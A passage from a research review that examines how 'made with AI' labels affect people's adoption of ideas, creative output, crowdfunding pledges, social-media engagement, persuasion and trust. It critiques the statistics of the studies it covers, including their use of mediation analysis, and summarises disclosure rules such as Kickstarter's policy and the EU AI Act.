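where *d* is the difference between an object's two ranks and *n* is the number of objects. For *n* = 5 this becomes 1 − Σ*d*²/20, so a correlation of 0.8 means that the squared differences add up to 4, as when two neighbouring pairs of objects swap places. There are 120 ways to order five objects. Eight of them give a correlation of 0.8 or more, and another eight give −0.8 or less. If difficulty had nothing to do with adoption, a correlation at least this strong would turn up in 16 of 120 orderings, so the exact two-sided *p*-value is about 0.13. For 0.3 it is about 0.68.

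Neither correlation is significant, and even a significant one would not be enough, because the claim is that the correlation is larger for labelled examples than for unlabelled ones. Adding thousands of participants would not help much, because the comparison is between objects and there are only five. The researchers call the finding speculative and ask others to test it. This experiment provides almost no evidence that a label makes people rely on a machine when they are stuck, although it is plausible that they do.

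### What the labels were compared with

The experiment measures a disclosure effect, so the result depends on what people in the unlabelled conditions believed.

Participants had good reason to suspect that some unlabelled ideas came from AI. Before starting, every participant read that they would "see ideas from prior participants and even from AI (i.e., ChatGPT)". Each person also went through several conditions, so many saw unlabelled AI ideas after a round with labelled ones, and could have learned what to look for. Labels may therefore have added little to what participants already suspected.

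Labeling two of the six ideas as AI also tells participants that the other four came from people, just as a disclosure rule makes projects without a notice look human-made. Participants who prefer human ideas can then focus on those four, while those curious about AI can focus on the other two. A lower adoption score with labels could therefore come from dislike of the AI's ideas or from interest in other people's.

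The examples also differed in more than the label. The AI's ideas were comparable across conditions, but the human ideas came from earlier participants in the same condition, so people in a labelled chain read ideas by others who had also seen labels. The researchers chose this design to see how effects build up. The comparison therefore gives the total effect of labelling a whole chain and can't isolate how one person reacts to a label.

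The adoption score can also count coincidences as adoption. Someone can write that a tire makes a good swing without having taken the idea from ChatGPT, because it is a common idea. A fair baseline would be the similarity between AI ideas and the ideas of people who had not seen them, which is what Doshi and Hauser used. Without that baseline, we can't tell how much of the score reflects adoption. Comparing labelled with unlabelled conditions removes this problem only if coincidences are equally common in both.

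Participants also got feedback after each object on how unusual their idea was compared with the previous person's. That may have discouraged copying from anyone, and may be one reason AI ideas had so little influence on originality.

Finally, the researchers used GPT-3.5 with only a short prompt and five-word answers. Newer models might offer ideas worth borrowing more often, but it is hard to find a repeat of the experiment that uses one.

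### Brainstorming with a partner who is supposedly a chatbot

Several experiments had people chat with a partner instead of reading examples. They kept the partner the same and changed only what people were told about it, so they measure the effect of the label.

The best-known experiments are in *IdeaBot* (Hwang and Won, 2021), which predates ChatGPT. Online participants had ten minutes to think of ways to save water and energy while chatting with a partner who proposed ideas from a list of ten. In the first study, the partner was either a simple scripted chatbot or a research assistant, and participants knew which. In the second, everyone chatted with the research assistant, but some thought they were talking to a chatbot. In the third, everyone chatted with the chatbot, but some thought it was a person.

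*Electronic Brainstorming With a Chatbot Partner* (Wieland, de Wit and de Rooij, 2022) describes a similar experiment in which 120 Dutch speakers, most of them students, discussed overpopulation with a partner. The partner was always a script that sent 14 prepared ideas at set times, regardless of the replies. The table shows the average number of ideas each participant contributed in each study.

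| Study | Actual partner | Told "chatbot" | Told "human" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and Won, first (63 people) | As stated | 6.85 | 3.62 |
| Hwang and Won, second (68 people) | Research assistant | 5.29 | 2.70 |
| Hwang and Won, third (54 people) | Chatbot | 6.04 | 3.19 |
| Wieland and colleagues (120 people) | Timed script | 12.92 | 8.72 |

People offered more ideas when they believed their partner was a chatbot. In Hwang and Won's first study, the partner and the label changed together, and people offered 3.2 more ideas with the chatbot. Changing only the label from human to chatbot added 2.6 ideas when the partner was human and 2.9 when it was a chatbot, so the label could account for most of the difference in the first study.

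Hwang and Won also report that the ideas were more original and more detailed, but their statistics need some caution. They print the same six test results, to two decimal places, for the second and third studies, although the averages differ, so at least one set must be a mistake. Recalculating from the printed averages and standard deviations gives a clear difference in the number of ideas in both studies (*t* of about 4.3). For originality, the difference is clear in the second study (*t* of about 3.4, assuming equal-sized groups) and borderline in the third (about 1.9). The paper also doesn't explain why some groups average 0.76 on an originality scale whose lowest score is 1.

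They also excluded people who did not believe what they were told. In the third study, this removed 11 of 65 people. The screening targeted those who thought their supposedly human partner was a bot so, as in Todasco and Cesare's experiment, random assignment no longer guarantees that the groups are alike.

Wieland and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping all participants, and they describe their result as a replication, with a large effect (*d* of roughly 0.9). But their two introductions differed in more than the partner's identity. People in the chatbot condition read that its ideas came from previously collected data, which might have led them to think that any new ideas had to come from them. The other group read that they and a student would see each other's ideas. Afterwards, the two groups rated their partner as about equally human, at 4.0 on a seven-point scale. If the label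 hardly changed what people thought of the partner, the wording of the instructions becomes a more likely explanation for the effect.

They also report that the chatbot label made ideas more diverse, with participants' ideas covering 30 categories on average instead of 22. The increase came mostly from people having more ideas. Each idea added about 2.3 new categories in the chatbot condition and 2.5 in the other, so the ideas themselves were no more varied.

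The experiments show that people say more when they think they are working with AI, but neither set shows that people's ideas are better. In 2021 and 2022, chatting with a bot was unusual, and some of Hwang and Won's participants described it as "cool" or tried to outdo the machine. Ashkinaze and colleagues doubted that this novelty would last once ChatGPT became popular, and their participants did not produce more original ideas when they knew that the examples came from AI. But the tasks were too different to tell us whether the chatbot effect has faded.

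Repeating these studies with a modern chatbot is difficult because participants can often tell what they are talking to. In *Two-Player Alternate Uses Test*, Hemmatian, Keshmirian and colleagues (2026) had 62 students think of uses for objects with a human partner and with GPT-4. The researchers told the students which partner was which, partly because GPT-4's delays and wordiness had given it away in earlier tests. The students' ideas were about equally original with both partners. On a five-point scale, they scored 0.11 points higher with the human, with a plausible range from 0.37 higher to 0.16 lower. Like other co-creation studies, this one can't separate the effect of knowing that a partner is an AI from the effect of the ideas it contributes.

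The same study offers tentative evidence that the content of the examples matters. Before some of their chats, students read 16 prepared ideas about a different object. Those who read highly original human ideas later produced ideas that scored 0.32 points higher on originality than those who read GPT-4's ideas. The groups were small and uneven, and Hemmatian and colleagues are repeating the test with more people.

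Researchers who study judgments have tested every combination of a partner's real identity, human or AI, and the identity participants were told. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, some participants saw an AI's responses presented as another person's, and others saw people's responses presented as an AI's. Mislabeling the source is easier with judgments than with conversation, because a single answer contains few clues to who gave it. The same design would probably work with short written ideas, such as five-word uses for a tire.

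### The same suggestions under another heading

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Momentum Transfer*, came closer to testing this. They asked 247 people for ways to reduce plastic pollution in cities, in two rounds. Some saw two or three suggestions from GPT-4 in the first round, some saw them in the second, and a control group saw none. The suggestions appeared under either "AI-generated ideas" or "Ideas from others". The second heading doesn't say that people wrote the suggestions, but most readers would assume they did, so comparing the two headings comes close to measuring the effect of an AI label.

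In Fan and colleagues' study, people whose suggestions had the AI heading felt more influenced by them and produced solutions closer to them. People who dislike AI would be expected to do the opposite. The result also differs from Ashkinaze and colleagues' finding that a label made no consistent difference to adoption. One reason may be that Fan and colleagues' participants had no human ideas to use instead.

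The difference between the groups may simply come from formatting that drew more attention to the suggestions labeled as AI. The AI heading was in bold and had an icon beside it, while the "Ideas from others" heading had nothing similar. Most people who saw the "Ideas from others" heading suspected an AI anyway, so the two groups may have mostly believed the same thing about the source.

The control group provides a baseline, which the chain experiment lacked. The control group's solutions were an average distance of 0.84 from the AI's suggestions, compared with 0.59 for people who saw labelled suggestions early. So seeing the suggestions did make people's solutions more similar to them than they would have been by coincidence. These distances are much larger than the embedding model normally gives for texts on one topic, possibly because the researchers rescaled them, so the gap between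 groups is more informative than the distances themselves.

A label can also change whether people try to create something themselves. *Artificial confidence?* (Dolan, 2025) describes seven experiments by Reich and Teeny with 6,801 people. Participants saw a joke, poem, drawing, story or caption and were told that it came from either an AI or another participant. Those who thought it came from an AI were more confident that they could do better. More people also wanted to write a story themselves after reading one with the AI label.

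In one of the experiments, participants then wrote captions for a cartoon. Those who had seen the AI label thought more highly of their own captions, but outside judges found them no better than the others. This fits the chain experiment, where labels did not make ideas more original. It also fits the chatbot experiments, if people there offered more ideas because they were more confident. Greater confidence would also explain why labels affected the number of ideas but not their quality scores.

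### Forgetting which ideas were the AI's

In all of these experiments, people produced their ideas within minutes of seeing the label. Outside the laboratory, someone may read an AI's suggestion and use it in a meeting a week later, when the label can only matter if they remember it.

In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) tested how well people remember whether they used AI for an idea or its wording. They gave 184 people eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, and asked for five short ideas for each. For half of the problems, participants had to take the ideas from a chatbot that ran on GPT-4.1 mini, and for the other half they worked alone. Participants then wrote one sentence about each idea, again with the chatbot half the time. About a week later, they saw their sentences mixed with unfamiliar ones. For each sentence they remembered working on, they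 said whether they had produced the idea and the wording alone or with AI support.

They identified the source of the idea correctly 65.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The table shows estimates for each combination.

| Who came up with the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Idea's source remembered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% |
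| Participant | AI | 64.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% |

When participants had written a sentence about an AI's idea themselves, they usually claimed the idea as their own, even though they had copied it out of a chat window and had known for certain where it came from. Someone who only saw a label on one of six examples would probably remember the source less well.

Some of this may be guesswork rather than false memory. During the test, participants saw their sentence but not the original idea. A person who couldn't remember might reasonably assume that the idea had the same source as the wording. That guess would be right when one source had produced both and wrong when the sources were mixed, which matches the results. The mistake is the same in practice, because a writer who has to declare AI use months later will also have only the finished text to go by. Participants also overestimated their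 accuracy on ideas by 12%.

Forgetting makes disclosure less effective because an idea loses its label once somebody repeats it as their own. The chain experiment was designed so that when a participant copied one of ChatGPT's labelled ideas, the next people in the chain saw the copy as a human idea, without the AI label.

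## Does disclosure change what people fund, watch or come to believe?

People lose nothing by rating a story about 6% lower because it has an AI label. They have more at stake when deciding whether to pledge $50 to a stranger's board game or support a new law, and they might react more strongly to the label or ignore it. Some of the evidence on such decisions comes from real platforms, where creators rather than researchers decide which content gets a label, so labelled and unlabelled content may also differ in other ways.

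### Kickstarter's disclosure rule

On August 29, 2023, Kickstarter began requiring creators to state whether and how generative AI contributed to their projects. Each project's page shows the answers in a "Use of AI" section. Wang and Liang (2026), in *How to Disclose?*, studied 35,832 projects that ended within about a year before or after the rule took effect. They used difference-in-differences, subtracting the change among other projects from the change among AI projects.

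Wang and Liang also adjusted for each project's category, funding goal and duration, and for the creator's past successes. They estimate that the rule reduced the money AI projects raised by 39.8% and the number of backers they had by 23.9%. AI projects also became 5.7 percentage points less likely to reach their funding goal, and Kickstarter creators who miss the goal get nothing.

The 39.8% drop describes a typical project, not the total amount of money raised. A few projects raise millions and most raise little, so Wang and Liang analyzed the logarithm of each project's total plus one dollar, which measures proportional changes. The estimate on that scale is −0.507, and *e*^−0.507 is about 0.60, a drop of about 40%. Very small projects count for a lot on this scale, because a project that raises nothing instead of $100 lowers the average about as much as one that raises $1,000 instead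 of $100,000.

Wang and Liang identified AI projects by searching titles and descriptions for 132 terms, such as "neural network" and "ChatGPT". Backers could read the same text, so they could already see that these projects were related to AI before the rule added a formal statement. Measuring the disclosure effect, Y(A,A) − Y(A,none), would require backers who saw the same projects with no mention of AI.

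The search flagged 14.9% of all projects, including projects that never disclosed any use of AI. If that share was the same before and after the rule, about 3,000 flagged projects ended under the rule, but only 1,185 carried a disclosure. The rest may include gadgets with AI features or books about AI, and it isn't obvious why the rule would reduce their funding.

The rule may also have changed which projects mention AI. Before it, AI projects raised about 25% more than comparable projects, probably because many creators mentioned AI as a selling point. Afterwards they raised about 25% less. Before the rule, a card game whose creator had used an image generator without saying so would have counted as an ordinary project. Once the creator has to disclose this, they may well mention it in the description too, which puts the game in the AI group. If such projects usually raise less than AI gadgets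 do, the group's average falls even if no backer minds the disclosure.

Wang and Liang checked that the gap between AI projects and other projects held roughly steady in the year before the rule. This makes it less likely that AI projects were already in decline, but it can't show whether the rule itself changed the mix of projects.

Wang and Liang ran a second analysis of 4,880 projects, which matched those that disclosed AI use with similar projects from before the rule. The estimated drop in funds was larger, at 63%. But creators did not have to disclose AI use before the rule, so some of the earlier projects may not have used it. Wang and Liang argue that the estimates are too small because some creators hide their use of AI. That is true if those creators' projects are typical, but if creators with the strongest projects are the most likely to hide it, the estimates are too large.

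The rule probably reduced funding for AI projects, since the drop is large and appears in every version of the analysis. It is much less certain how much of the drop came from backers reacting to the statement.

### Different wordings of the same disclosure

Wang and Liang also ran four preregistered experiments in which people read about a Kickstarter project and rated their willingness to pledge from 1 to 7. Each experiment used two versions of the project's AI disclosure, the original from its Kickstarter page and a ChatGPT rewrite. The table shows the average ratings.

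| What varied in the disclosure | Low version | High version |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the work AI did | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| How specifically it explained the use of AI | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| How personal and honest it sounded | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| How enthusiastic it was | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Everyone in these experiments saw a disclosure, so the results can't show whether disclosing AI use costs a project money. They do show that the wording of the disclosure affects pledges, at least hypothetical ones. The differences are very large, but each experiment had fewer than 70 people in its main analysis. Wang and Liang excluded 52 of the 318 participants for not perceiving the wording as intended, though including them gave similar results.

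Among the real projects, too, those with specific, personal disclosures raised more than those with vague or gushing ones. Creators who write a careful disclosure probably take care over everything else, so this comparison alone would be weak evidence that the wording helped. Wang and Liang partly addressed this problem by adjusting for the style of the whole project description.

### Likes and clicks on social media

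In *Made with AI* (2024), Carney, Riveros and Tully compared TikTok posts from before and after the platform required creators to disclose AI-generated content. They analyzed 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, according to *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement*, a Science Says summary for marketers. Posts with a disclosure got 7 to 8% fewer likes and about 7% less engagement overall.

With about 130 posts per account, researchers can compare a creator's labelled posts with the same creator's other posts, which removes differences in popularity between creators. But the posts also differ in content, and viewers may like a generated video less than a filmed one whether or not it has a label.

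Some unlabelled posts contain AI-generated material. AI Forensics, a research group, found that only about half of the TikTok content with AI-generated imagery carried a label, and that creators often put their own disclosures in a long list of hashtags, where few viewers would notice them. Both problems would make the effect of a clear label look smaller than it is.

The latest version of the TikTok study includes eight preregistered experiments, which can compare reactions to the same post with and without disclosure. In these, Carney and colleagues also found that disclosure reduced engagement. They attribute the drop to viewers feeling less connected to the creator, partly because viewers think the creator put in less effort. The drop disappeared when the disclosure named a tool that seemed to require effort, such as Photoshop's neural filters.

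*The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness* describes a field experiment with more than 1.8 million consumers that measured behavior rather than stated intentions. Disclosing that an influencer was AI-generated reduced link clicks and the number of people who watched at least three seconds of the video.

Other experiments found no drop. Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?*, a guide from a public relations agency, describes one with 911 people. Labels helped them recognize AI content but did not significantly change how likely they were to like, comment on or share it. The experiment was probably too small to rule out a drop. Even if it had only two groups, it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.19 standard deviations or more. Two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025) found smaller effects,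 with labels reducing people's stated likelihood of liking a post by 0.17 and 0.09 standard deviations.

The Decision Lab's *This Video Was Made by AI* describes a study by Chen, Wang and Hao that found the opposite. They showed 479 people in China a screenshot of a short product video, and those who learned that AI had made it were more willing to engage with it, although they thought less of its quality. Curiosity might explain their greater willingness, and it might fade as AI videos become common. Overall, the evidence suggests that AI labels cause a modest average drop in engagement, much smaller than the drop in funding that Wang and Liang estimate.

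### Labels on political arguments

People can dislike a message and still find its argument convincing. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,601 Americans in July 2024. GPT-4o wrote one message about each of four policies on which few people have firm views, such as paying college athletes a salary. Participants rated their support for one policy from 0 to 100, read the message about it, and rated their support again. The researchers randomly assigned them to be told that an expert AI model wrote the message, that a human policy expert wrote it, or nothing about the author.

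The text was identical in all three groups, so the experiment measures both the label effect and the disclosure effect. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 points on average. The table shows how much the AI label changed people's support for the policy after they read the messages.

| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI label against human label | −1.04 | −2.89 to 0.80 |
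| AI label against no label | +0.11 | −1.73 to 1.96 |

Neither difference is statistically significant. The interval for the disclosure effect makes it unlikely that an AI label removes more than 1.7 of the 9.7 points, which is less than a fifth of the persuasive effect. The label effect is less certain, since the data are compatible with a loss of almost a third. Gallegos and colleagues designed the experiment to detect a difference of 3 points, so it would usually miss a real difference of 1 point.

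Most participants believed the label they saw (94.6% of those with the AI label and 89.3% of those with the human label). When the researchers excluded those who didn't, the label effect grew to −1.82 points, just short of statistical significance, but this removed about twice as many people from the human-label group as from the AI-label group. Among people who saw no label, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest weren't sure.

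Gallegos and colleagues consider the comparison between AI-labeled and unlabeled messages more relevant to policy, because most proposed rules would leave human-written messages unlabeled. That is right when a rule first takes effect. Once readers start to take a missing label as a sign of a human author, though, the relevant comparison is closer to the one between AI and human labels, where the evidence for "no effect" is weaker.

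The researchers tested whether five participant characteristics changed the result, and only age did. Older people were 3.13 points less persuaded under the AI label than under the human label (interval 0.46 to 5.80). This result remained just significant after correction for multiple tests (*p* = 0.044).

The messages relied on evidence and expert endorsements, which may have made distrust of their author matter less. A reader can judge whether a statistic supports a policy without knowing who chose the statistic. Gallegos and colleagues expect that an AI label would weaken a personal story more. The labels also described both the AI and the human author as experts, which may have offset some of the distrust that a plain "AI-generated" label would cause.

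### When the source is evidence

Labels matter more when people rely on the source to decide whether something is true. In the two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labelling AI images reduced people's belief in the claims the images implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A photograph of a flooded street is evidence that the street flooded because a camera had to be there. An AI-generated image isn't evidence of a flood, so viewers are right to believe the claim less once they learn that AI made the image.

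The same reasoning applies to news headlines, which few readers can check. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024), Altay and Gilardi found that an AI label lowered people's ratings of a headline's accuracy and their willingness to share it, even when the headline was true or a person had written it. Readers assumed that AI had written the labeled headlines entirely, with no human oversight.

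Health information is in between, because people can judge the argument but have to take many of the facts on trust. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (2026) describes studies by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset this. It also describes an experiment by Ballot and others in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. The conversations reduced belief in the theories, especially when people thought they were talking to a human.

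People may also say they would ignore an AI's message and still be influenced by it. In *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins had 547 people read an email or social media post in favor of remote work, and only then told them who had written it. Participants rated how likely they were to use the information in forming their own opinion, from 1 to 7. The average ratings were about 5.4 among those told that a person had written it alone, 5.1 for a person with AI help, and 4.3 for AI alone. Only the rating for AI alone differed reliably from the others.

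Everyone had read the text before learning its source, so the label can't have changed how carefully they read it. But Sahebi and colleagues measured what people said they would do, while Gallegos and colleagues measured whether people's opinions changed. These results can differ because someone can sincerely intend to discount an argument and still end up agreeing with it.

### Health messages and what people learn from them

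In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues tested whether disclosure affects what people remember. In December 2024 they showed 1,500 American adults four real Instagram posts from the CDC, the main US public health agency. The posts were about antibiotics, strep throat, melanoma and hearing loss. As far as the researchers knew, the agency had not used AI to make them.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five conditions. In two, a badge and caption stated that AI had generated or edited the posts. In the third, they stated that no AI was involved. The fourth and fifth groups saw posts that didn't mention AI, but the fifth group then read that, according to news reports, the CDC had used AI for such posts and decided not to disclose it.

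The labels were therefore false disclosures on human work. Comparing these posts with unlabelled ones gives Y(H,A) − Y(H,none), which shows how people react to an AI label on a well-made post but isn't the disclosure effect defined earlier.

People who saw an AI label from the start rated the posts 0.18 points less credible on a seven-point scale, or about 0.22 standard deviations. This is close to the average penalty for stories and poems. The penalty did not detectably differ between labels that mentioned generating and those that mentioned editing.

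They also answered fewer questions about the posts correctly. Long and colleagues describe this as knowing 17% less, but the figure seems to refer to the odds of a correct answer, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Their statistical model gives an effect of −0.19 on the logarithm of the odds, which lowers the odds by 17% (*e*^−0.19 ≈ 0.83). Participants got about 79% of the eight questions right on average. If 80% of answers are correct without a label, the odds are 4 to 1, and lowering them by 17% gives 3.3 to 1, or about 77% correct. That is a loss of roughly a quarter of a question out of eight, whereas losing 17% of what people knew would be more than a whole question.

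The AI label reduced learning slightly. It probably didn't do so by distracting people, since those who saw an equally prominent label saying AI was not used learned as much as those who saw no label. The AI label had no detectable effect on whether people clicked a link for more information, though few people in any group did.

When people learned only afterwards that the CDC had used AI, they rated the agency 0.51 points less trustworthy on a seven-point scale. Disclosing it from the start lowered the rating by only 0.01 points. Much of the larger drop may be a reaction to concealment rather than to AI, because the late group learned both that the CDC had used AI and that it had hidden this. People might react the same way to news that the agency had concealed its use of an advertising firm. Long and colleagues did not include a group that learned of some other concealment, so the result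 is stronger evidence that hiding things harms trust than that using AI does.

### What disclosure rules require

The best-known legal requirements for disclosing AI use are in Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act. Companies that supply generative AI must mark its output in a way that software can detect, unless the tool only helps with standard editing. Organizations that use AI to make realistic fake images, audio or video must disclose it. They must also disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. According to Sherlock Communications, these obligations have applied since August 2, 2026, and some violations carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

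The exception for reviewed text is broad. A campaign group that used GPT-4o to write the messages in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment would have to disclose that if it published them unread, but probably not if an editor checked them first and the group took responsibility for them. The rule for text also doesn't cover most short stories and poems, because they aren't meant to inform the public. Readers in the European Union can therefore still come across a lot of AI writing with no visible label.

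Some platforms require people to disclose AI use. Kickstarter's rule is unusually broad. It covers the use of AI in developing, designing or promoting a project, and the company may suspend projects that break it. TikTok's rule is narrower. When it was new, the law firm BCLP described it as requiring a label on AI-generated content that contains realistic images, audio or video. Labels have not kept AI content off TikTok. Tubefilter (2026), a trade publication, cites a finding by the software company Kapwing that low-effort AI videos make up more than half of the posts TikTok recommends to new accounts.

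These rules mostly stop applying when someone restates an AI's idea in their own words. A comedian who performs a chatbot's joke on camera has not posted any AI-generated images or sound, so TikTok's rule does not cover the video. An official who reads a chatbot's proposal and writes her own version has published human-written text, and her rewriting removes the hidden mark on the chatbot's output. Kickstarter's rule arguably does cover a board game whose central idea came from an AI, because the AI contributed to its development. But nothing on the project's page would reveal this, so the rule depends on creators being honest and remembering where the idea came from. Zindulka and colleagues' participants often could not remember whether an idea was their own or an AI's after a week.

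## Why would a label matter when the content is the same?

If two groups of readers see the same poem under different labels and rate it differently, the label must have changed something they believe or feel. An AI label might make people think that little effort went into the poem, that it isn't authentic, or that it doesn't draw on anyone's experience. It might also remind them that they dislike AI. Or they might be unsure how good the poem is and reasonably treat its source as a clue.

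### Effort

The *effort heuristic* is the habit of judging something's quality by how much effort seems to have gone into it. Kruger, Wirtz, Van Boven and Altermatt described it in 2004 after three experiments in which people judged a poem, some paintings, and medieval arms and armor. The researchers varied how much effort the makers had supposedly put in. People gave higher ratings when they thought the work had taken longer, especially when its quality was hard to judge in other ways, according to *Do we overvalue the difficult?* (2003), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution.

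Most people assume that AI works quickly, so an AI label should lower ratings. Telling people that the AI worked hard should raise ratings again.

The evidence for the effort heuristic is weaker than its fame suggests. *The effort heuristic*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, describes a 2023 attempt by Ziano and others to repeat two of the three original experiments. The result for paintings held up, but the result for the poem failed with one group of online participants and was mixed with another. The poem result matters here because most of the evidence on AI labels comes from writing.

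People also don't always take effort as a good sign. In *Of great art and untalented artists*, Cho and Schwarz (2008) led some people to think that good art takes effort and others to think that it takes talent, and the two groups drew different inferences from the same information. For everyday drawings, *The effort heuristic in little-c evaluations* reports an "effort-derogation effect".

Effort might help explain why labels barely change ratings of app and startup ideas. In seven studies with 1,463 people, Burgmer, Forstmann and Stavrova (2019) found that people give more credit to the person who carries out an idea than to the person who had it, largely because carrying it out seems like more work. If people don't expect an idea to take much work, learning that a machine produced it gives them little reason to rate it lower.

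### Why inferred effort and ratings can disagree

Todasco and Cesare asked their readers how long the author had spent writing and refining the story. They averaged the logarithms of the guesses so that a few very long ones would not dominate. The typical guess was 148 minutes with the human label, 75 minutes with no author line, and 6 minutes with the AI label. Readers who guessed a longer time enjoyed the story more, both overall (a correlation of 0.29) and among those who saw the AI label (0.37). But the label did not significantly affect enjoyment or any other rating.

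To connect these results, they used *mediation analysis*, which splits the effect of a label into a part that passes through some third variable, the mediator, and a part that doesn't:

total effect = *a* × *b* + *c*′

*a* is the label's effect on inferred time (the mediator), *b* is how much enjoyment (the outcome) rises with inferred time among people who saw the same label, and *c*′ is the rest of the label's effect on enjoyment. The table shows each part in points on the seven-point enjoyment scale. The total is the sum of the two parts.

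| Story | AI label compared with | Through inferred time (*a* × *b*) | Remainder (*c*′) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Endless Summer* | Human label | −0.99 | +1.11 | +0.11 |
| *The Endless Summer* | No author line | −0.74 | +1.08 | +0.33 |
| *Firefly Summer* | Human label | −0.61 | +0.05 | −0.56 |
| *Firefly Summer* | No author line | −0.56 | +0.53 | −0.03 |

Taken literally, the results imply that the AI label lowers a story's rating by half a point to a full point by making the story look quick to write, and that some other effect of the label usually offsets most of this drop. Perhaps readers hold an AI to a lower standard and are pleasantly surprised.

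A simpler possibility is that inferred time has little effect on enjoyment. Readers who love a story may infer that it took a long time to write. Inferred time and enjoyment would then be correlated under every label, but a label that reduced inferred time would barely change enjoyment. The rest of the label's effect would come out positive only because the parts have to add up to a total near zero.

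Results from the readers who saw no author line favor this second explanation. Their time estimates were about twelve times as long as those of readers who saw the AI label, but they rated the story slightly lower. The groups are too small to settle the question, though.

### Authenticity and its rivals

Raj and colleagues attribute the penalty they found mainly to authenticity, roughly the sense that a work is genuine. They measured authenticity in eight of their 16 experiments. In all eight, the AI label made the writing seem less authentic, and the penalty was no longer significant once they adjusted for authenticity. *The authenticity penalty* reports a total effect of −0.327 in their pooled analysis, of which −0.292 passes through authenticity and −0.034 does not, so authenticity would account for about 89% of the penalty.

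Other measures explain the lower ratings nearly as well. In Study 1c, the experiment with first-person and third-person stories, Raj and colleagues also asked how human the writing seemed, how much emotion it evoked, how meaningful it was and how much effort it had taken. The table shows how much lower the ratings of third-person stories were with the AI label, after adjusting for one measure at a time.

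| Adjusted for | Creativity | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.20 | −0.24 |
| Humanness | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Emotional response | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Meaningfulness | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| Authenticity | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| Effort | +0.36 | +0.30 |

Any of these measures could appear to explain the penalty. In Study 1d, the first experiment with alien characters, Raj and colleagues judged that effort explained it best. Several later experiments measured readers' views of the author instead, and in those the penalty also disappeared after adjusting for whether readers thought the author understood human feelings.

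Raj and colleagues prefer authenticity as the explanation because it worked every time they measured it, it still predicted ratings after they adjusted for the other measures, and they find it the most elegant. But effort also removed the penalty in all three experiments for which they report it, so consistency alone only slightly favors authenticity over effort.

### What mediation analysis assumes

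Raj and colleagues assigned the labels at random, so the label's estimated effects on ratings and on perceived authenticity are both sound. They did not randomize perceived authenticity itself. Its link to ratings, *b*, comes from comparing readers who saw the same label but rated the story's authenticity differently, and those readers may differ in many other ways.

Mediation analysis assumes that nothing else affects both how authentic people say a story is and how they rate it, and that liking a story doesn't make it seem more authentic. Both assumptions are doubtful when people answer several questions in a row about a story they have just read.

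Suppose, to invent an example, that an AI label makes readers like a story 0.3 points less for some unknown reason, and that liking varies between readers with a standard deviation of 1 point. When asked about authenticity, readers simply report how much they liked the story, with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.5. Among readers with the same label, the analysis will find

*b* = 1² / (1² + 0.5²) = 0.8

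and credit authenticity with 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 of the 0.3 points. A researcher would report that authenticity explains 80% of the penalty, although in this example it explains none of it.

Participants' answers overlap a great deal. In Study 1c, authenticity correlated with meaningfulness (0.66), humanness (0.64) and effort (0.57). The analysis can't show which of these, if any, is the cause. The measure that appears to explain the most may just be the one that best captures a reader's general opinion.

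The problem is clearest in the result for effort. The AI label lowered perceived effort by 1.23 points, and each point of effort was associated with 0.46 points of creativity, so the label should have lowered creativity by 0.56 points. The actual drop was only 0.20, leaving an unexplained bonus of 0.36 for AI, much like the one in Todasco and Cesare's data. Readers surely know that ChatGPT writes fast, but they may not mind as much as the correlation implies.

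There is also some evidence that liking a text influences beliefs about its source. *Beauty Is Human* reanalyzes an experiment by Porter and Machery in which 230 people rated ten poems without being told who wrote them, then guessed the source of each. People were 11.5 percentage points more likely to guess that a human wrote a poem for each extra point they gave it on a seven-point quality scale. However, they may already have suspected a source while rating the poem, and that suspicion could have influenced the rating.

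### Changing the effort directly

A better test is to change the supposed cause and see whether ratings follow. Magni, Park and Chao did this in their fourth experiment, which varied both the creator and the stated effort. Bianchi, Branchini and colleagues (2025), in *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, report the order of the creativity ratings, from highest to lowest:

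- a human who made a high effort
- a human who made a low effort
- an AI that made a high effort
- an AI that made a low effort

Effort raised ratings for both the human and the AI. But a low-effort human still got higher ratings than a high-effort AI, which is difficult to explain if an AI label matters only because it implies low effort.

In *Will people embrace AI art?* (2026), Zhang, Huang and colleagues asked 60 students in Shanghai to rate 78 paintings. All were AI-generated, but their labels credited human artists, ordinary AI tools or "SuperPainter", an invented AI said to take 30 to 40 minutes over each picture. The students rated the pictures credited to SuperPainter above those credited to ordinary AI for creativity, beauty and delicacy, though they didn't like them significantly more. The pictures credited to humans got the highest scores on every rating.

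The students had also read that SuperPainter's makers had spent four years and 500 million yuan on it, which is a reason to expect better pictures regardless of effort. They still ranked humans first of the three creators for effort, so the remaining gap between humans and SuperPainter could reflect effort too.

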